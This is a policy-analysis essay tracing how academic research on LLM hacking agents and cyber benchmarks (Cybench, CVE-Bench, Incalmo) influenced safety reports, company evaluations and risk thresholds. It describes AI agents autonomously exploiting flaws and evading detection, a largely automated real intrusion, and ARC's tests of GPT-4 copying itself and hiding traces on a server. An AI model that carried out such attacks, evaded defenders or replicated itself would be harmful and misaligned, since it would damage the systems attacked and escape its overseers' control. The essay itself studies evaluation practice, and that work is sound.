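To support their view that AI could not manage long attacks, the writers describe agents that run irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of an attack, and cannot recover from simple errors without human help. Three of their four sources are the Incalmo preprint, PentestGPT, and Happe and Cito's *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, whose title suggests a paper about successes rather than failures.

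All three do describe such failures, so the citations are accurate, but the research is old. PentestGPT's experiments date from 2023, and the Incalmo preprint came out in January 2025. By the time the third edition appeared, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes complete the attack on the Equifax copy without Incalmo. Two months after the edition came out, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished its 32-step network attack in some attempts.

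The writers' conclusion was defensible when they reached it. They could not have known about AISI's result, and Sonnet 4.5 still made no progress on more than half of the networks. But failures in 2023 show little about what models could do in 2026, and the text does not name the models the studies tested. The delay arises partly because researchers need months to run an experiment and write it up, and the report's writers then need months to collect and review the results. Models saturate a benchmark within a year or two, so a report can summarize every source accurately and still be out of date.

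The edition does cite more recent academic evidence of what AI can do. It uses Incalmo again, along with another laboratory study, to show that AI can independently probe networks for weaknesses. "Independently" is accurate in that no person intervened, but Incalmo's models planned the attack and left the technical work to conventional software, a detail that would have been useful to policymakers.

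### From experiments to incidents

The editions differ most in the kind of evidence they use. The interim edition explains hacking agents with a diagram from the Illinois paper. The February 2026 edition begins with a diagram of the stages of a cyberattack, adapted from a framework by researchers at Google DeepMind, and then examines how attackers use AI at those stages.

A table compares trends in real attacks with evidence that AI contributed to them. Its 14 sources are reports by AI developers, security companies, public agencies and the World Economic Forum, and none is an experiment with an exploitation agent. The document also describes a case that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers had automated 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion and humans stepped in only for critical decisions. A government can learn more about the present danger from one such case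 than from another benchmark score, because the case shows what a real attacker managed to do.

Evidence from incidents also has weaknesses. Companies choose which cases to publish, and the writers acknowledge that better detection could explain an apparent rise in attacks. They also warn that scores in controlled settings offer limited insight into real attacks. One AI system finished in the top 3% of the high-school competition picoCTF but solved no challenges in the professional-level PlaidCTF. Experiments and incident reports are therefore useful for different questions and can't substitute for each other.

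Competitions outside the main academic projects also feature prominently. The section's summary describes an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a contest and placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The main text attributes the 77% to the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where the competitors used AI systems, and does not mention the top 5% ranking. The summary seems to have merged two competitions. Such errors matter more in a summary, which busy officials are most likely to read.

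### What the writers asked governments to do

None of the three cyber sections recommends a policy because of a particular hacking experiment. They mostly describe trade-offs. The January 2025 section, for example, warned that restricting research on attacks could weaken national defences, especially if other countries did not do the same. The February 2026 section advised policymakers to support open research where it helps defenders and to limit the spread of attack tools. The references for that advice concern the general problem of research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

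Academic work more directly affected the writers' conclusions about testing. The third edition's writers cite a preprint by Turtayev and colleagues, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, and a company's results to show that outsiders had sometimes gotten better performance from a model than its pre-release tests had. They conclude that benchmarks can understate the danger. The January edition's warning about near misses, which relies on Cybench, also concerns how much to trust a score. Both points hold even after models have saturated the benchmark.

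### Documents in the United States, Europe and California

Other official documents from the same period are less directly connected to the experiments. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It recommended that the government monitor the models' risks rather than restrict them, on the grounds that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. No single hacking result could have justified that recommendation. The Illinois experiments would not have made a strong case for restrictions either, since the open models in the website and one-day papers failed to exploit any of the vulnerabilities they were tested on.

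In its draft guidance on misuse, from July 2024 and January 2025, NIST asks developers to work out how people might misuse a model and to measure that risk, but it does not require any particular benchmark. NIST's practical testing depends much more on universities and is better evidence of academic influence than the guidance. Its assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July 2026, for example, included results from Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench.

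Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess the risk of "cyber offence" and three other serious risks. They can use benchmarks, simulated attacks and other methods, and the code does not require any particular academic test. Companies can therefore replace a saturated benchmark, but readers cannot tell from the code which research shaped a company's assessment.

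A group of academics prepared California's report on frontier AI policy at the governor's request and published it in June 2025. The report adopts the International AI Safety Report's broad risk categories. Any hacking research that reaches readers this way is second-hand, and its meaning may have changed. The group's main proposals include more transparency, independent assessment and whistleblower protection. The group argues for them largely from the history of other industries, such as tobacco and energy, so flaws in hacking benchmarks would not undermine them.

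In the United States, the link between research and official testing may become harder to see. Constantin reports that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Secrecy keeps developers from training models on the test tasks, but it also means the test has no public reference list. If its designers borrow a task or scoring method from a university benchmark, outsiders may never find out, and researchers will not be able to correct misreadings of their work.

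## Whether the research set the agenda for testing at companies and government institutes

AI companies and government institutes choose their own tests, whatever the summaries for officials contain. Academic hacking agents came too late to affect whether these organizations tested for hacking at all. The agents had some effect on which tasks were used, mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, and very little on which results should lead to stronger safeguards.

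### Hacking was on the list by 2022

In August 2022, 18 months before the first Illinois paper, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in cybersecurity and other fields to test GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) includes their findings. Contracted security experts checked whether GPT-4 could help find, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. The model could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough to fit in its input, but it was bad at building exploits. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no improvement on existing tools for exploiting flaws or moving through a network, though it was more useful for drafting deceptive emails.

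The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for a different danger, that it might copy itself and acquire resources. ARC put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding the model's traces on a server. OpenAI published the results four months before the Vienna group's first paper, so an outside group had already built something close to an exploitation agent by then.

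*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) then set out the general case for dangerous-capability evaluations. The May 2023 preprint has 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and research institutes. Hacking comes first in its table of nine dangerous capabilities. The description covers finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading both human and automated defenders. None of the main academic projects has since tested all four. The acknowledgements include the participants of two events in February 2023, one of them a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations.

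Governments and companies formally took up the topic over the following months. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested for risks, including cyber capabilities. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September. Britain launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November. In December, OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which listed cybersecurity as one of four risk categories to track.

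Google DeepMind described its own tests in a March 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, led by Mary Phuong, who had worked on the May 2023 paper. The cyber tests were CTF tasks at three levels, listed in the company's later report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The easy level was the academic benchmark InterCode-CTF, the medium level was an in-house set, and the hard level came from Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. The results were poor. Gemini Ultra 1.0 did only marginally better on InterCode-CTF than an open model from Salesforce, according to Heckel's Cambridge master's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024).

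| Date | Companies and governments | Academic work on hacking agents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI starts recruiting experts to test GPT-4 | – |
| February 2023 | Workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations | – |
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes GPT-4's cyber results | – |
| May 2023 | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | – |
| July 2023 | US voluntary commitments | *Getting pwn'd by AI* |
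| August 2023 | – | PentestGPT |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | – |
| October 2023 | – | *LLMs as Hackers* |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | InterCode-CTF |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | – |
| February 2024 | – | Illinois website paper |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability paper | – |
| April 2024 | – | Illinois one-day paper |

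Given these dates, the Illinois papers cannot be why any of these organisations began testing for hacking. Google DeepMind's paper came out a month after the first Illinois paper, which is too little time to design, run and write up tests of several kinds of danger. The work from Vienna and Singapore could in principle have influenced the documents from the second half of 2023, but by then OpenAI had already published results, and Shevlane and colleagues had put hacking at the top of their table.

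Academics probably helped to put hacking on the list of risks to test, but through forecasts of misuse rather than experiments on agents. OpenAI chose its test areas based partly on risks already observed in language models and partly on users' interests. It also acknowledges that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Shevlane and colleagues warn that people could misuse models for cyberattacks, citing a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI written partly by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge.

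Once governments had named the risk, companies had another reason to test for it. Google writes in *Gemini* (2023), the updated report on its first Gemini models, that it chose outside testers for their expertise in areas that included those in the White House commitments, the US executive order and the declaration from the Bletchley summit. Cyber capabilities were one of these areas. The testers designed their own methods and worked on a model version from December 2023.

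### The first in-house tests

OpenAI arranged for experts to test GPT-4, but such testing is slow and hard to repeat on the next model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports results from an automated suite of 172 CTF tasks from high-school, college and professional competitions. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1% of the professional ones. The model often began sensibly, but it failed to change strategy when the first one did not work, or filled its context window by printing large files.

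The Vienna group and the PentestGPT team had reported much the same weaknesses in 2023. The overlap is poor evidence of influence, because anyone who ran such an agent at the time would have seen them.

The Illinois one-day paper was already public when the card appeared. In that paper, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 published flaws in real software, while the card reported that the newer GPT-4o solved 1% of professional CTF puzzles. The conditions were very different, since the Illinois agent had descriptions of the flaws and could search the web, but each result on its own would have given a very different impression of how dangerous these models were. OpenAI knew about the Illinois findings because the group had disclosed them to the company, yet the cyber tasks it reported for GPT-4o were still all CTF puzzles. At least in the short run, the best-known academic result did not change OpenAI's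 testing method.

Security professionals and students had competed in CTF puzzles long before language models existed, so nobody needed an academic paper to think of them. By early 2024, academics had packaged some of the puzzles as tests for language models. Google DeepMind adopted one of these, InterCode-CTF, but used it at the easy end of its test suite, where the company least needed outside help.

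### From puzzles to real flaws and networks

In the one-day paper, published in April 2024, Fang and colleagues complained that all earlier work on the subject, including their own website paper, had used toy problems or CTF exercises that did not reflect real deployments. Companies moved toward more realistic tests about a year later. Anthropic wrote about Incalmo in March 2025, and OpenAI later adopted CVE-Bench, which came out the same month. The US and UK institutes' joint tests still used CTF puzzles in late 2024 but covered networks and real flaws by July 2026.

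The order of events is consistent with academics leading and companies following. But models also got better at puzzles that year, which would have pushed any tester towards harder, more realistic tasks. Google DeepMind is the most useful case for separating the two explanations because it published a long account of how it designed its new tests.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a preprint from March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues criticised existing evaluations as often ad hoc. They wrote that most tests skip whole phases of an attack and give defenders little idea of what to do. For example, a company that learns a model does well on a reverse-engineering puzzle still does not know where to spend its security budget. They argue that the main danger is that attackers could use AI to quickly and easily carry out stages of an attack that used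 to require scarce skill or a lot of time.

The team looked at more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat-intelligence staff, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and SQL injection. It then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take up a large share of the attacker's resources. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated what it would take for a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Equifax breach. The researchers priced that person's time at $500,000 a year and counted any stage that took at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck. Preparing malware or exploits was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks, reconnaissance in seven, and exploitation itself in four.

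Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, supplied Google DeepMind with 50 unpublished CTF challenges for the tests. Some involved single flaws, some evading detection, and some whole simulated networks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them.

| Difficulty | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Basic checks | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

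The model's success rate was 40% for staying hidden, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Most academic projects measure exploitation, the skill at which the model did worst. The groups of tasks are small, and Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the tasks on staying hidden were easier partly because they needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. The ranking may therefore not hold for other models. Still, a tester who used only exploitation tasks would not have found that this model was best at staying hidden.

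Rodriguez and colleagues cite academic work, including PentestGPT, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench, Cybench and Incalmo, but none of the Illinois papers. They mention CTF benchmarks mostly to show what is missing from them, such as networks with many machines, and Incalmo appears only in a list of elaborate scaffolds. The earlier benchmarks influenced their test in a weak sense, since it was designed partly in reaction to them, but the design came from Google's incident records, Google's own staff and a vendor.

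When Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, InterCode-CTF and the in-house puzzles had become too easy and the Hack The Box machines were still too hard, so none of the three distinguished well between models. Google also used 48 challenges from an outside vendor, arranged according to the new framework. The model solved six of the 12 hard ones, with 30 to 50 attempts at each. Google judged that it had passed an early-warning line but not the company's threshold for dangerous help with cyberattacks, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. The tests that led to these changes came from the vendor, and InterCode-CTF, the only academic test in the suite, was no longer useful.

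### Why companies use academic tests anyway

Google DeepMind is not typical of AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) lists the benchmarks its member companies cite. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench, OpenAI cites CVE-Bench, and Anthropic also cites CyberGym. Meta also cites the latest version of its own CyberSecEval. The only entry for Google DeepMind is SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming.

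The simplest explanation for this popularity is that the tests are ready to use. At the Illinois group's pace of 5 to 24 hours per task, a company would need between 200 and 960 hours of skilled work to build its own equivalent of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks. Google writes in *Gemini 2.5* that each new benchmark can cost more and take longer than the last because fewer people can make it. The expense would be trivial for a company as large as OpenAI, but the work would still take up significant time from people who can write working exploits.

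Academic tests also give a company's results some outside credibility. Heckel mentions the criticism that developers' own safety tests may serve more to limit their legal liability for obvious problems than to make models safe. A developer that chooses its own secret tasks invites that suspicion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that outsiders should be able to inspect a test's design, scoring and difficulty. Its catalogue of evidence lists NYU CTF Bench and Cybench alongside tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

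Publishing challenges can make them less reliable as tests, however, because models may have trained on them. Google DeepMind wanted unpublished challenges for this reason, and the Frontier Model Forum gives the same warning about CTF puzzles with published solutions. A company that wants both credibility and secrecy can hire an outside vendor, but the vendor depends on the company for income. Universities are more independent, at least when the company does not pay for the research or help write the paper.

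The third advantage is realism, and the evidence that it changed how companies test is stronger than for the others. Anthropic and OpenAI already had their own CTF suites when they adopted Incalmo and CVE-Bench, so they were not simply short of tasks. They wanted networks and real applications, and academics had built some. CVE-Bench is the better example of academic influence, because an Anthropic employee co-wrote the Incalmo paper.

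### What would have happened without the papers

If no university had published a hacking agent after 2022, OpenAI would still have had its security experts and could still have collected 172 puzzles from competitions. Google DeepMind would have lost little besides its easy level. AISI had its own private puzzles, and Anthropic had expert-built challenges that mattered more to its early decisions than Cybench did.

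Companies could also have arrived at realistic tests on their own, because their usual way of planning leads to them. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack what, by which steps, and where AI would help. It recommends describing the steps with frameworks that security staff already know, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques. It suggests basing the scenarios on past disasters, including NotPetya, and on yearly reports of real incidents.

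*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, follows a similar order. The developer first describes the risk, then picks tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, and then decides how to measure performance on them. The developer must also explain why success at those tasks is a good sign of real-world skill. A developer that took this seriously would find it hard to defend a suite made up entirely of puzzles, even if researchers in Illinois had never criticized them.

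The market for private testing supports the same conclusion. Irregular's challenges, which Google DeepMind used in 2025, are also the main cyber evidence in the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026. Reflection, the company behind Beam, could have downloaded Cybench for free but chose a vendor's suite, which it ran with its own general-purpose scaffold.

The argument that companies would have developed such tests anyway is weakest for OpenAI and CVE-Bench. OpenAI had money, staff and an existing test suite, but still used an outside collection of flaws in a formal assessment. It might have built a similar collection a few months later, since it is at least as able as a university to reinstall old software. But that is easy to claim in hindsight, and companies often put off work that nobody is pressing them to do. A reasonable guess is that the papers led some companies to adopt realistic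 tests months earlier but did not change the direction of testing.

Vendors and companies keep most of their test tasks secret, so without the academic papers, journalists, officials and rival researchers would have had few scores they could check or compare. The companies' agenda would not have changed much, but outsiders would have found it harder to dispute the companies' claims.

### Shared money, models and staff

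Academics and companies may have built similar tests because they shared the same influences, possibly including funding. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, which partly funded the first two Illinois papers, invited proposals for benchmarks that would measure how well language-model agents do consequential real-world tasks. The first Illinois paper appeared only three months later, so the call probably did not prompt that project.

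Open Philanthropy was interested in the subject before the call, however. It had also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, two of whose researchers, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, helped to write *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. It therefore funded some of the general argument that companies should test for dangerous abilities and some of the academic experiments that measured one such ability. A funder with firm views can lead two groups to agree even if neither has influenced the other. Shared funding would explain the choice of topic better than the details of the experiments, since nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy chose the 15 flaws or the scaffold.

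Companies also asked for the kind of research they later used. In 2024, Anthropic started an initiative to fund third-party evaluations, which Fang and colleagues cite in the teams paper. When academics measure what a company has said it wants measured, the company has set at least part of their agenda.

Access to models and software mattered even more. In early 2023, OpenAI's testers named GPT-4's limited input length as one of its main weaknesses for cyber operations. But for the website paper, Fang and colleagues used OpenAI's newly released Assistants API, a standard interface that let GPT-4 call tools, read documents and keep track of earlier steps. They write that an agent built with it can take as few as 85 lines of code. The API's release made the experiment easy for every company's security staff at the same time as it did for academics. Later projects, such as ExploitGym, depended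 even more on access to models and software.

People moved between these organisations as well. Jade Leung, who helped organise the February 2023 workshop while at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AISI. Paul Christiano of ARC, another author of the May 2023 paper, became head of AI safety at the US institute. Yoshua Bengio, also an author, went on to chair the International AI Safety Report. They already had a list of dangerous capabilities with hacking at the top, so they knew the subject was important before the 2024 preprints appeared.

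Ideas and tools also went from government to universities. Heckel ran his thesis experiments with Inspect, evaluation software made by AISI, and planned to share the results with the institute. He tested agents on retired Hack The Box machines and found that the newest open models were about as good as a leading closed one at simple attacks with common tools. This contradicted the Illinois finding from a few months earlier that open models could exploit nothing.

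Because so much passed in both directions between academia and the companies and government institutes, the better evidence of academic influence comes from specific choices that shared causes do not explain. One example is OpenAI's use of CVE-Bench, since the company took the actual tasks. The general move towards realism is weaker evidence because funders, more capable models or security experts could also have led to it.

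### Who sets the thresholds

Members of the Frontier Model Forum usually include some version of two hacking thresholds in their frameworks. A model may cross the first by helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second by carrying out complete attacks without human help. The Forum, which based its account on discussions among experts from the member companies, calls this an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community.

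Neither threshold mentions an academic benchmark, and at least one hardly changed after the papers appeared. In December 2023, OpenAI's "Critical" level already described a model that could develop working zero-day exploits without human intervention, and the version the Forum quotes in 2026 contains the same idea. The academic work published in between, most of it on known flaws, could not have been the source of that standard and did not lead to a weaker one.

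Google DeepMind rewrote its threshold for help with attacks, basing it on expected harm instead of attackers' costs. In mid-2025, the threshold required a model to cut an attacker's overall costs or resources by at least a factor of ten, which matches the cost argument of Rodriguez and colleagues. The new wording, in the Forum's list from February 2026, requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A score on Cybench or CyberGym would not be enough to show whether a model met either version.

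*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, does base a warning threshold on an academic benchmark. It recommends an early warning when a model's "safety score" on Cybench falls below 0.6. If that score is the share of tasks a model fails, the warning comes when the model solves more than 40% of them. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, but the company did not consider the result important to its assessment. The two organisations therefore gave the benchmark different weight, although their percentages are not exactly comparable because they used different agents and rules.

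If a threshold is a fixed score on a public benchmark, outsiders can see when a model crosses it. But the threshold stops being useful once models saturate the benchmark, as they have with Cybench. The Forum is more cautious. It says that one evaluation is unlikely to show whether a model has reached a threshold, and concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of results would.

Academic tests have played a more modest role below the thresholds. Google reasons that a model that does badly on its CTF suite cannot fully automate an attack, but might still save human attackers time in the phases of an attack that CTF puzzles leave out. OpenAI used CVE-Bench in a similar way for its "High" level. In this role, an academic test can affect a decision even though the company alone wrote the standard.

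In the Beam report, Reflection gives a model a "Limited" cyber rating if it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially add to the threats that comparable open models already pose. The definition gives no score that would count as material, so much of the rating is left to judgement.
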